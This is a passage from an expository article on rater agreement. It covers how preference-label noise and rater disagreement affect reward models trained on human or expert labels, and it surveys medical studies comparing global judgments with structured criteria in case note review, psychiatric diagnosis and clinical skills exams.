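| 63% | 0.25 | 3.8 times |
| 55% | 0.34 | 10 times |
| 52% | 0.40 | 25 times |

As raters agree less often, the number of labels needed to train a reward model rises slowly at first and then steeply. At 73% agreement, the rate among InstructGPT's labelers, a developer can make up for randomly flipped labels by roughly doubling the dataset. At 55%, collecting enough expert labels becomes very expensive.

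In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) prove a result of this form for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They say their method extends to reward models. The proof assumes that every pair has the same flip rate, and that the developer knows this rate and corrects the loss for it. It also assumes that the model is linear in a fixed set of features and that the training answers cover those features well. The proof also compares upper bounds on error, so the multipliers in the table are rough guides.

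Calculating e from A assumes that both raters have the same flip rate and that all disagreement is error. If their flip rates differ, 73% agreement could come from one rater who never errs and another who flips 27% of labels. Disagreement can also come from close pairs. Two raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model with no extra flips would agree 73% of the time on pairs where each has an 84% chance of choosing the better answer. To the extent that close pairs explain the disagreement, e is lower than the value in the table.

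Random label flips shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores unless the developer corrects the loss for them. If 90% of clean labels would favour answer A, a flip rate of 0.16 reduces that to 77%, and the fitted gap falls from 2.2 to 1.2. A still scores higher, as it will for any flip rate below 0.5. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that ranking the answers correctly is enough when a system generates several and keeps the best. In reinforcement learning the size of the gap also matters, because training balances the reward against a penalty for drifting from the original model, but a developer can partly compensate by lowering the penalty.

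### Where the flips fall

Suppose that half the pairs in a dataset have a clear winner, on which raters always agree, and the other half are so close that raters effectively choose at random. Two raters will then agree on 75% of pairs overall, and none of the labels on the clear pairs will be wrong. If wrong labels were instead spread evenly across the dataset, the same 75% agreement would imply that about 15% of the labels on clear pairs were wrong, including some where the rejected answer was the safe one. Random labels on the close pairs lead the reward model to give those answers similar scores, which is correct. If it ranks two of them in the wrong order, the user receives an answer that is almost as good.

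*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated errors of this kind by drawing 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless labels. If flips at that rate were spread evenly across all pairs, the formula above would call for nine times the data. But labels drawn this way are wrong mostly on close pairs, and the scaling trend found with noiseless labels persisted with a slightly looser fit. The researchers suspect that noisy labels need more comparisons to show the trend as clearly.

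Some training methods treat close pairs differently. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability that a label is flipped vary from pair to pair, and gives no weight to pairs where that probability is 0.5, on the grounds that the preference is ambiguous.

When each pair has only one label, automatic cleaning can catch the most harmful flipped labels, those on clear pairs, but it can't tell which labels on close pairs are wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) calculates how reliably flips can be detected. Even someone who knew the true gap between two answers, and thought a flip as likely as not, would misjudge whether the label was flipped with probability 1 / (1 + exp(gap)), which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Finding every flip in a dataset of n labels takes gaps of around log n, or about 10 for 20,000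 labels.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Labelling errors can be systematic. If physicians, like the crowdworkers described earlier, miss more mistakes when an answer sounds confident, their wrong labels will tend to favour confident answers. The reward model then learns to score confidence highly, and more labels from similar physicians will strengthen that bias.

Luo and colleagues simulated random label flips and flips tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference, at rates from 10% to 40%. With correct labels, the average error in the direction of the learned preference was about 0.15. Random flips raised it to 0.38 under ordinary DPO, and feature-dependent flips raised it to 0.59. They note that random flips leave the direction unchanged when the data are symmetric and plentiful, but a minority of feature-dependent flips can change it.

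Sometimes most of the labels are wrong. Suppose answer B is friendlier than A but gives a dangerous dose, and physicians notice the dose in only 20% of readings and otherwise choose on tone. Then 80% of the labels will favour B, and so will the reward model. Two physicians will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, which is not far below the agreement rate of the InstructGPT labelers, but this rate doesn't show that they usually agree on the wrong answer.

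*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows more generally that when evaluators pay different amounts of attention, the Bradley–Terry estimate can be wrong even with unlimited data. Unless someone measures attention, the labels reveal only the product of attention and the true gap. A 60/40 split could mean that attentive raters saw a small difference or that inattentive raters mostly missed a large one. Ghafouri and colleagues note that RLHF implicitly assumes that combining the labels of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. This assumption fails in the dosing example because the combined labels reflect the physicians' inattention.

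### Averaging several raters

For scale ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula extends the earlier example of averaging three raters to any number k. If one rater's ICC is ρ = items / (items + error), averaging divides the error by k:

reliability of the average = items / (items + error/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Solving for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a target T:

k = T(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − T))

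The first two rows below use coefficients from Jafari and colleagues, who had three psychiatrists score AI replies about mental health. The higher coefficient is their overall figure, and the lower one is for how well replies handled boundaries and disclaimers.

| ICC of one rater | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 11 |
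| 0.087 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 42 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 4 |

A panel of 11 psychiatrists is expensive, and a panel of 42 is not feasible for most projects. These panel sizes also depend on the raters making independent errors.

Paying several raters to label each preference pair is often a poor use of money. With a flip rate of 0.16, a majority vote of three raters is wrong about 7% of the time. By the earlier formula, the dataset then needs 1.35 times as many pairs as it would with clean labels. Each pair needs three labels, so the total is about 4 times as many labels as a clean dataset would need. Labeling more pairs once each takes only 2.2 times as many. Repeated labels make sense when suitable pairs are scarce, and for a test set, where each wrong label distorts the result. They are also the only way to measure how often raters agree.

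A deeper problem with averaging is that the reliability in the formula approaches 1 as k grows, however much the raters disagree about what a good answer is. The formula treats interaction as error around the average opinion of all the raters who could have been on the panel, so the scores converge to that average.

Suppose half of a large group of psychiatrists want a chatbot to refer distressed users straight to a crisis line, and the other half want it to explore their feelings first. The first half rate the referral 5, the exploratory answer 1, and a mixture of the two 3.5. The other half swap the 5 and the 1 but also rate the mixture 3.5. The mixture then has the highest average, 3.5 against 3 for each of the others, though it is nobody's first choice. Jafari and colleagues object to such averages because they may not match any expert's clinical judgment. A compromise on tone may suit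 everyone, but in an emergency a halfway answer could be worse than either approach. Adding more psychiatrists makes the average more precise but doesn't settle whether it is the right target.

### Groups that want different things

With pairwise labels from the same two halves, the fitted gaps are instead all zero, because half the psychiatrists choose one answer and half choose the other on each of the three possible pairs. A 50/50 split between people with firm convictions has the same effect on a reward model as a pair of identical answers. The equal rewards provide no training signal to change how often the language model uses each approach.

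If 60% of the psychiatrists, rather than half, prefer the direct answer to the exploratory one, the gap becomes log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. Training can turn this small gap into a strong preference. According to a standard formula that Chowdhury and colleagues use, ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(gap / β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 58. A language model that began by giving each answer half the time would end up giving the majority's answer 98% of the time.

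The flip formula would be misleading here. Two psychiatrists drawn at random from the 60/40 group agree 52% of the time, which corresponds in the table above to a flip rate of 0.40 and a need for 25 times the data. But more data would only make the estimate of the 0.41 reward gap more precise. Where both camps agree, such as on rejecting a dangerous dose, their labels reinforce each other and the reward model learns the shared preference as usual.

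*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled labels ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model free to give each answer any score. With more than two answers, this ranking can differ from a majority vote. If 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, the model ranks B first, even though most raters prefer A. B's average is 70% (40% against A and 100% against C), while A's is 60%.

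| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model puts B first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. If the developer had left C out of the dataset, A would have come first. This undermines one of the advantages Bramley gives for paired comparison, that the estimated gap between two items doesn't depend on what else raters compared them with. This independence holds only if the data fit the model, and they don't when raters have conflicting rankings. The choice of which answers to show raters can then change which one the model ranks first.

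Raters can exploit this too. If A's supporters falsely reported that they preferred C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda counts are known to create incentives to misreport, though a hired physician who never sees the other labels has little opportunity to misreport strategically.

Comparisons also don't record how much each answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to most users, but a few can't afford college without it. Trained on the majority's labels, the chatbot learns to leave it out. In the same way, a chatbot could learn to omit a medical warning that bores most readers but protects a few.

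How much rater disagreement distorts a reward model depends on the kind of disagreement. If the differences between raters behave like random noise with the same distribution for every answer, the model learns to rank answers by their average benefit. In general, though, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Fitting a model to numerical ratings can recover it in principle, but then differences in how harshly raters score no longer cancel out, as they do in comparisons.

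Zhang and colleagues found that reward models reflect disagreement even less clearly in practice than theory suggests. In the HelpSteer2 data, a model trained on combined ratings predicted an average difference of 1.57 points between two answers when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.22 when they were divided. Training on every annotator's rating separately did not solve the problem. Majority voting makes it worse, because with a large enough panel, a 60/40 split produces the same label as unanimous agreement. The researchers also concluded that more than 75% of disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request, so random label flips describe most of them poorly.

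### Why no single threshold works

Four datasets can have the same 68% agreement and need quite different treatment.

| Why two raters agree 68% of the time | What the reward model learns | Effect of more labels |
|---|---|---|
| Each flips 20% of labels at random | The shared preference, with smaller gaps | Makes up for the flips, at about 2.8 times the clean amount |
| They always agree on the clear pairs (36% of the total) and guess on near-ties | The clear preferences, and similar scores for the rest | Little, because little has gone wrong |
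| Raters miss a dangerous dose in 80% of readings | To prefer the dangerous answer | Makes the wrong preference more certain |
| 80% of raters want one approach and 20% want another | The majority's approach | Measures the split more exactly |

If raters choose the first and second answers equally often, kappa is 0.36 in every row. A rule that rejected labels with kappa below 0.40 would discard the second dataset, which is fine to use, along with the third, which is dangerous to use. A rule that accepted labels with kappa above 0.30 would keep both.

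A developer needs to know how much of the disagreement comes from raters judging particular responses differently (interaction) rather than from some raters being harsher overall (severity), and whether it falls on clear pairs or close ones. Showing raters some of the same pairs again helps separate careless labels from firmly held views. Checking a sample against a reliable reference, such as a formulary, can reveal errors that most raters share. How much random error is tolerable depends on how many labels the developer can afford. If stable differences of opinion remain, someone has to decide whose standard the model should follow, because a reliability coefficient can't be used to settle that.

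## Structured and global judgment of the same medical records and patients

Hospitals check the quality of their care by having staff reread patients' records, or case notes. A reviewer can give a global verdict on the care, or go through a list of criteria and note which ones the hospital met. Having the same people use both methods on the same records avoids the problem, described earlier, that ICCs from different sets of items can't safely be ranked.

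### Two methods, one set of records

The closest test is *Comparison of case note review methods for evaluating quality and safety* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2010). In it, 38 staff at nine English hospitals reviewed 684 records of patients with flare-ups of heart failure or of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition. Sixteen were doctors, 13 were nurses or other clinical staff, and 9 were audit staff with no clinical training. Each reviewer read a record and scored the care overall from 1 to 10, on a scale with only the two ends defined. The same reviewer later went back to the record and noted whether it met each of about 30 criteria, which the researchers had developed from clinical guidelines. Reviewers had a day's training in the methods, but the trainers deliberately did not try to change their personal standards of good care.

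Doctors' pooled ICC was 0.52 for global scores and 0.88 for criterion scores (the share of criteria met). It was 0.46 and 0.74 for nurses and other clinical staff, and 0.47 and 0.61 for audit staff. These are averages, and there were large differences between the small groups of colleagues who reviewed the same records.

| Reviewers | Condition | Records (global, criteria) | ICC, global | ICC, criteria |
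|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three doctors | Heart failure | 49, 46 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Two doctors | COPD | 48, 50 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Two doctors | Heart failure | 18, 14 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Two doctors | Heart failure | 12, 12 | −0.44 | 0.64 |
| Two nurses or other clinical staff | Heart failure | 21, 21 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Two nurses or other clinical staff | COPD | 49, 48 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Two nurses or other clinical staff | COPD | 26, 25 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
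| Two nurses or other clinical staff | Heart failure | 48, 50 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Two audit staff | COPD | 48, 29 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Agreement was higher with criteria than with global scores in six of the nine groups and lower in three. The median ICC was 0.65 for criteria and 0.33 for global scores, so criteria had a real advantage, but it was much less uniform than the pooled figures suggest. The doctors' ICC of 0.88 depends heavily on one pair who reviewed 14 records. Hutchinson and colleagues weighted estimates by precision, and an ICC close to 1 counts as very precise even when it comes from few records. The other three groups of doctors had ICCs of 0.64 or 0.65, hardly better than the audit staff's.

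The comparison isn't perfectly even. The researchers converted global scores, but not criterion scores, to ranks before calculating the ICC. This removed differences in severity from the global scores, which probably favours them. But reviewers always applied the criteria second, when they already knew the record, and the criterion score also benefits from adding up many items, as in the earlier ten-criterion example. Hutchinson and colleagues reported no ICCs for individual criteria, so their result doesn't establish that reviewers agreed on each criterion.

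Global agreement fell further when the reviewers came from different professions, with an ICC of 0.43 between doctors and nurses and 0.24 between doctors and audit staff. This may be because they focused on different things. In their written comments, doctors mostly discussed diagnosis and treatment, nurses discussed care plans and the routines of care, and audit staff tended to list what had happened. For COPD admissions, 81% of doctors' reviews contained an explicit judgment of the care, compared with 54% of nurses' and 4% of audit staff's. These differences fit the idea that reviewers weight aspects of care differently, although some may simply have been unable to judge a treatment. A developer who mixes professions on a panel should expect agreement to fall more on global ratings than on criterion ratings.

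### What the criteria missed

Hutchinson and colleagues also compared the two methods' scores, converting both to percentages. Doctors averaged 78.7 on the criteria and 76.8 on the global scale, and audit staff averaged 75.4 and 78.5. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. Nurses and other clinical staff averaged 77.5 on the criteria and 71.2 on the global scale, a significant difference.

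The researchers describe the results for doctors and audit staff as reasonable agreement, but similar averages are weak evidence of that. If one record gets 40 on the global scale and 80 on the criteria, and another gets 95 and 55, the averages are identical but the two methods disagree about which patient had better care. In the published plots of individual records, global scores tended to be lower than criterion scores when care was poor and higher when it was good. A reviewer who sees a serious failing can give a 2 out of 10, whereas on a checklist the same failing may lower the score by one item in thirty, or not at all if no criterion covers it.

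Few of the more than 100 reviews that judged the care unsatisfactory described a single identifiable accident. Reviewers more often described a series of minor shortcomings that together put the patient at risk. Adding up scores on separate criteria treats each shortcoming as a small deduction, so it will understate the danger they pose together.

In the second part of the project, doctors reviewed 1,565 records from 20 other hospitals. Criterion scores were fairly high everywhere, and global scores varied more.

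| Hospital averages | Lowest | Highest | Spread, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPD, global (1–6) | 2.9 | 5.5 | 52% |
| COPD, criteria (0–13) | 7.9 | 11.5 | 28% |
| Heart failure, global (1–6) | 3.1 | 5.1 | 40% |
| Heart failure, criteria (0–11) | 7.0 | 9.3 | 21% |

Each hospital had only one reviewer per condition, working on that hospital's own records, so we can't tell from the data whether a low average reflects poor care or a severe doctor. Some of the extra spread in the global scores probably comes from differences in severity between doctors, though doctors may also have noticed differences in care that the criteria couldn't cover.

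Outside evidence doesn't settle whether the global or the criterion scores were more valid. Neither differed significantly between hospitals with high and low death rates. In the first part of the project, doctors' global scores for COPD were higher at low-mortality hospitals while their criterion scores were not, and for heart failure the criterion scores differed instead. Death rates are a poor check on either score, since a dying patient can receive excellent care. Hospitals with higher global scores for heart failure were more likely to meet national targets, with a correlation of 0.77. For COPD, however, hospitals with higher global scores had fewer staff who said that patient care was the hospital's top priority. Hutchinson and colleagues tested many such correlations, and some will have arisen by chance.

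The team recommended using both methods, and later developed a version of the global one. In *A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2013), doctors scored three phases of care and then care overall, on a six-point scale with an anchor for every point, and wrote down their reasons. Their scores matched their reasons. For the patients who died, favourable comments outnumbered critical ones by 21 to 1 when the overall score was 6, and critical comments outnumbered favourable ones by more than 3 to 1 when it was 1. Only one doctor read each record, so it is unknown whether a second would have given the same score. The reasons are still useful for resolving disagreements, because they show whether two reviewers saw different things or weighed the same things differently.

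### Judging whether a death was preventable

Whether better care would have saved a patient is a harder global question than how good the care was, because the reviewer has to imagine what would have happened with better care. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) analysed 653 reviews of 191 deaths in the UK and 383 reviews of 111 deaths in the US. The reviewers were practising doctors trained in the task, and they used a form that directed them to the relevant parts of the record. They then rated how preventable each death was, both on a five-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not" preventable and as a likelihood from 0 to 100.

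| Share of variance | UK, five-point | UK, 0–100 | US, five-point | US, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between deaths | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Rater severity | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Interaction and occasion together | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The first row is the ICC for a single review, which is low and almost the same on both scales. The finer scale didn't help because rounding wasn't the main source of disagreement between doctors. The five categories already accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the percentages. If one doctor thinks a death was 60% preventable and another thinks 5%, they disagree on either scale.

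Removing severity wouldn't have helped much either. By the consistency formula given earlier, the UK five-point figure rises from 0.27 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.58) = 0.32. Most of the disagreement was interaction or occasion noise, and the two can't be separated because no doctor reviewed the same record twice. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues calculate that judging an individual death with a reliability of 0.80 would take about 12 reviews.

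Errors this large distort extreme ratings most. About 9% of individual reviews in each country called the death probably or definitely preventable. After statistically removing the differences between reviewers and the remaining noise, the researchers estimated that an average reviewer would give that verdict for fewer than 1% of deaths. Other doctors would therefore not have shared most of these verdicts. Similarly, if a developer collects one rating per answer and picks out the answers with the worst scores, many will be there because of who rated them. The lone reviewer may still be right, since one doctor may notice what the rest overlook, but the risk of error is a reason to get a second opinion before treating such a rating as fact.

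Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, gave 67 experienced doctors a day's training, written guidance, a structured form and an expert to consult. On the 486 deaths that two doctors reviewed, kappa was 0.45 for whether the death was more likely than not avoidable. Across all 3,400 deaths, the doctors judged 3.6% avoidable. If that rate also held in the double-reviewed sample, two reviewers would have agreed on about 96% of deaths, but when one called a death avoidable, the other would have agreed only about 47% of the time.

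These results are typical. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* (Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues, 2019) cites a meta-analysis by Goldman, in which peer assessments of care had an average kappa of 0.31, and a later review by Lilford and colleagues, in which kappas ranged from 0.32 to 0.70. Global judgments made with a structured form were near the bottom of that range. Hutchinson and colleagues report that in Lilford's review these judgments had kappas of 0.39 for whether care had caused harm and 0.35 for how well staff had delivered it.

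Reliability also varies with the condition being reviewed. Hutchinson and colleagues cite a study by Hofer and colleagues in which doctors' global reviews had a reliability of 0.46 for diabetes and heart failure but 0.26 for COPD. Hofer and colleagues attributed the difference to stronger evidence on how to treat heart failure, which would give reviewers more of a shared standard even without a list of criteria. Hutchinson and colleagues consider this explanation debatable.

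### Whether discussion helps

*Discussion between reviewers does not improve reliability of peer review of hospital quality* (Hofer, Bernstein and colleagues, 2000) tested whether reviewers' ratings become more reliable when they can talk, since one may point out a laboratory result that the other missed. Thirteen physicians reviewed 95 records of patients with dangerous laboratory abnormalities. They rated each record alone, then discussed it in pairs and rated it again.

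| Reliability of | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of care, within a pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Overall quality of care, between pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Whether care caused the abnormality, within a pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Whether care caused the abnormality, between pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Discussion made partners agree much more with each other but barely changed their agreement with physicians from other pairs, so each pair had settled on its own view. If discussion had mainly corrected oversights, all the pairs should have moved towards the same rating, because they were checking the same record. Even before discussing a record, partners agreed more with each other than with physicians from other pairs, probably because they had picked up each other's standards while discussing earlier records.

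This matters for expert labels because developers often have two experts settle their differences before a label enters the dataset. A high agreement rate after that discussion shows only that those two experts came to agree. To test whether the settled label is reproducible, a developer needs a second pair of experts who took no part in the discussion. Discussion may still catch plain mistakes, and it can help people write better criteria for other reviewers to follow.

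### Criteria that need judgment

Reviewers in the English study could check most of the criteria directly against the medical records. Other instruments split a verdict into parts that each require judgment, and these improve agreement much less.

In *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care* (Dharmar, Marcin and colleagues, 2007), two specialists in children's emergency medicine rated 178 records on a seven-point scale of appropriateness. They rated four parts of the care (gathering information, diagnosis, treatment, and plans for discharge and follow-up) and gave a global rating of the care overall, without instructions on how to score. For the average of the two raters, the ICC was between 0.48 and 0.59 for the parts, 0.60 for the global rating and 0.65 for the sum of all five ratings. The global rating was slightly more reliable than any of the parts, and the sum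 was slightly more reliable again, as the averaging argument predicts, but a single rater's sum had an ICC of only 0.48.

Raters' overall impressions probably influenced their individual scores somewhat (a halo effect). Each rater's global score correlated at 0.90 or more with the total of their other four scores, so the individual scores may have added little separate information. Children whose records contained a medication error had somewhat lower totals, which is weak evidence of validity, as the difference could have been chance (p = 0.076).

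Strahl and colleagues gave reviewers much more structure. They wrote 22 items for judging medical reports on whether people in Germany were fit to work, with detailed instructions and an anchor for each of four levels of deficiency. Nineteen physicians trained for two days, practised on three reports, and then reviewed 20 more. The study measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters rank the reports identically and near 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

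W was 0.39 for the global item, which was whether the report's argument held together. Only two of the 22 specific items had a higher W. The highest, at 0.89, was whether the report used the standard cover and back page. The lowest, at 0.09, was how well the report assessed the effect of a person's limitations on their working life, which is the purpose of such a report. As with the mostly safe answers in the earlier example, percent agreement could be misleadingly high. Physicians agreed 89% of the time on whether a report reflected current medical knowledge, but W for that item was 0.27.

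Reviewers seem to agree most when they can check a criterion by finding something specific in the text, such as "States the maximum daily dose." "Explains the risks adequately" requires a small global judgment, so two physicians can disagree about it for the same reasons they disagree about the whole answer. A developer who keeps only the criteria with high agreement may end up with a rubric full of items that are easy to check but unimportant.

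### Same information or same rule

Reviewers of a medical record all have the same file, but two psychiatrists who interview a patient separately can also disagree because they hear different things. In *Research Diagnostic Criteria*, Spitzer, Endicott and Robins (1978) distinguished "information variance", which arises when clinicians learn different things about a patient, from "criterion variance", which arises when they apply different rules to what they have learned. Structured interviews, in which the clinician asks set questions, address information variance, while written definitions of each disorder address criterion variance.

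*The Psychiatric Nomenclature* (1962) suggested that rules were the larger problem. Ward, Beck and colleagues examined 40 cases in which two psychiatrists had diagnosed the same patient differently. They attributed 62.5% of the disagreements to vague or overlapping diagnostic categories. They attributed another 32.5% to differences between the psychiatrists, such as how they interviewed or how much importance they gave a symptom, and only 5% to patients who changed their story.

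The American Psychiatric Association responded to such findings in 1980, when the third edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM, replaced loose descriptions with explicit criteria and rules for combining them. For major depression, the current rule requires at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks, one of which must be low mood or loss of interest. This is a structured judgment with fixed weights, but clinicians must still judge whether a patient's fatigue or guilt is serious enough to count.

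*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier et al., 2013) tested how well clinicians agree when they use the same diagnostic criteria but ask their own questions. Two clinicians saw each patient on separate occasions and interviewed them as they usually would. Of the 23 diagnoses with enough patients, 20 had a kappa between 0.20 and 0.78, and the other three were below 0.20. Major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, had the highest kappa (0.78). Post-traumatic stress disorder reached 0.67, but major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, had a kappa of only 0.28, and generalized anxiety disorder had 0.20. The trial's organisers called values from 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable", which is more lenient than the cut-offs described earlier.

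Studies with structured interviews have generally reported higher agreement. In *The Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-III-R (SCID) II* (1992), Williams, Gibbon and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.61 for current diagnoses when two clinicians separately gave patients the same structured interview. Among people who were not psychiatric patients, the average was 0.37, perhaps because fewer of them had clear-cut disorders. The structured interview can't account for the whole difference between 0.61 and the field trial results, because the patients and the edition of the manual also differed.

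Chmielewski, Clark and colleagues (2015) made a cleaner comparison in *Method Matters*. They used the same structured interview and criteria throughout, but varied how the second clinician got the information. The average kappa was 0.80 when the second clinician listened to a recording of the first interview, and 0.47 when they conducted a new interview with the patient. Patients' own reports of their symptoms were highly stable between the two interviews, so real changes in their condition are unlikely to explain the drop. Clinicians applied the criteria in much the same way when they had the same information, but asking set questions in separate interviews did not ensure that they got the same information. Using a recording may also inflate agreement, because the listener hears where the first clinician probed and where they moved on.

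Two raters of an AI answer are closer to the clinicians with the recording, since both read the same text. They still have different information if one looks up a dose and the other relies on memory, or if one skims. Giving both the same reference material should remove some of that difference. Any further gain from structure has to come from a shared rule. The high kappa for recordings depended on a rule that the profession had spent decades writing, and no comparable rule exists for the overall quality of a chatbot's advice.

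### Symptom scales

Clinicians use the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale to measure how severe a patient's depression is. The standard version has 17 items, such as low mood, guilt and insomnia. The clinician scores each item after an interview and adds up the scores. Hamilton supplied the items and brief scoring anchors but no interview questions. Total scores were usually reliable, but agreement on most single items was only fair or poor when two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately.

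*A Structured Interview Guide for the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale* (Williams, 1988) gives clinicians set questions for every item on the scale. In a trial with psychiatric inpatients, two clinicians who each used the guide agreed substantially better on most items than clinicians had in an earlier study without it. The improvement is plausible, though the comparison is between separate studies. The scoring rules were essentially unchanged, so most of the improvement presumably came from clinicians collecting the same information.

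Even with the guide, the original anchors don't make clear whether to score a patient who feels intense guilt only one day a week on that intensity or on an average over the week. In a later version of the scale, *The GRID-HAMD* (2008), clinicians rate intensity and frequency separately, and a grid converts the two into a score.

Neither revision changes how much each item counts. Three of the 17 items concern insomnia and together can add up to 6 points, while low mood can add at most 4. Two clinicians who follow the guide exactly may therefore agree that a patient who can't sleep is more depressed than one who is in despair but sleeps well. In *The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale*, Bagby, Ryder and colleagues (2004) reviewed decades of research and found that the total was mostly reliable but that many items contributed poorly to measuring severity.

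## Checklists and global ratings in clinical skills examinations

Set criteria improved agreement in most of the groups that reviewed medical records. Medical schools have compared checklists with global ratings for decades when testing practical skills, and in those tests checklists have little or no advantage.

### The examination and its two instruments

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move through a series of stations and perform a set task at each, such as examining a painful knee or stitching a wound. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* describes a typical examination as having about ten stations of 5 to 10 minutes each. Many stations use a standardized patient, someone trained to present the same complaint to every candidate.

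Examiners score the performance with a task checklist, a global rating scale, or both. A task checklist contains specific actions, such as "supplies oxygen", and the examiner marks each one as done or not done. On a global rating scale, the examiner rates how good the performance was, as a whole or in a few broad respects.

Many of these studies compare a detailed rubric with a shorter one, because their "global" scales are also divided into categories. In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine*, Read, Bell and colleagues (2015) used checklists of 8 to 40 items. They built their global scales by grouping those items into broader categories and adding others, such as time and motion. Each scale had six to eight categories, scored from 1 to 5, with anchors at 1, 3 and 5.

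### Agreement between examiners

*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) pooled results from 45 studies, covering 1,819 trainees, that used both instruments to measure the same skill.

| Pooled reliability (95% confidence interval) | Checklists | Global scales |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.81 (0.75–0.85) | 0.78 (0.71–0.83) |
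| Between stations | 0.69 (0.56–0.77) | 0.80 (0.73–0.85) |
| Between items on the same form | 0.66 (0–0.84) | 0.92 (0.84–0.95) |

Raters agreed with each other about equally well using checklists or global ratings, though results varied widely from study to study. Scores on the two instruments correlated at 0.76, so each accounted for about 58% of the variance in the other.

In 39 of the 45 studies, the same rater filled in both the checklist and the global rating. A rater who has just ticked every box is unlikely to give a poor global rating, which could make the two instruments look more alike than they are. The review also provides little evidence about conversation. As Sherbino notes in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 86*, it excluded studies with standardized patients, and 44 of the 45 studies assessed technical skills such as surgery and resuscitation.

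An older experiment avoids the first problem. Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996), in *The risks of thoroughness*, put 96 medical students through the same eight stations. Examiners used detailed checklists for 39 of them and a single global rating per station for the other 57. Inter-rater reliability was the same for both methods.

Marking a checklist also involves more judgment than its format suggests. In *Probing the effect of OSCE checklist length on inter-observer reliability* (Hurley, Giffin and colleagues, 2015), 57 emergency physicians watched the same four videos and marked yes/no items. Their marks matched those of a panel that had watched the videos repeatedly about 86% of the time overall, but only about 73% for a patient with vertigo. Intraclass correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.78.

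*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) found much lower agreement on a Dutch emergency-care course. Eight doctors watched videos of 22 family-practice residents handling a simulated emergency. The doctors judged whether each of seven or eight critical decisions was correct and whether it was timely, rated nine competencies from 1 to 7, and gave one overall mark out of 10.

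| What the doctors scored | ICC of one rater | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist: correct | 0.30 | 13 |
| Checklist: timely | 0.39 | 5 |
| Clinical competencies | 0.49 | 4 |
| Communication competencies | 0.27 | 13 |
| Overall performance | 0.50 | 4 |

The last column comes from a separate analysis and doesn't quite match the ICCs. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the ICCs gives about 10 and 7 raters for the two checklist dimensions. In both analyses, the checklist was less reliable than the single overall mark.

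In discussions afterwards, the raters, who included surgeons, anaesthetists and emergency physicians, disagreed about which checklist items were relevant. Another likely cause is that the checklist was too easy. Residents averaged 92% and 96% on these two cases in the original examinations, so there were few real differences between them for raters to agree on. Dankbaar and colleagues conclude that global scales should replace checklists in general. Two short checklists from one course can't support such a broad conclusion, especially given the pooled figure of 0.81.

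### Consistency across stations

Two examiners can agree perfectly about how well a candidate stitched a wound and still know little about how well that candidate would examine a knee. A licensing body needs a score that predicts performance on tasks outside the examination, so candidates' scores must be consistent across stations as well as between examiners.

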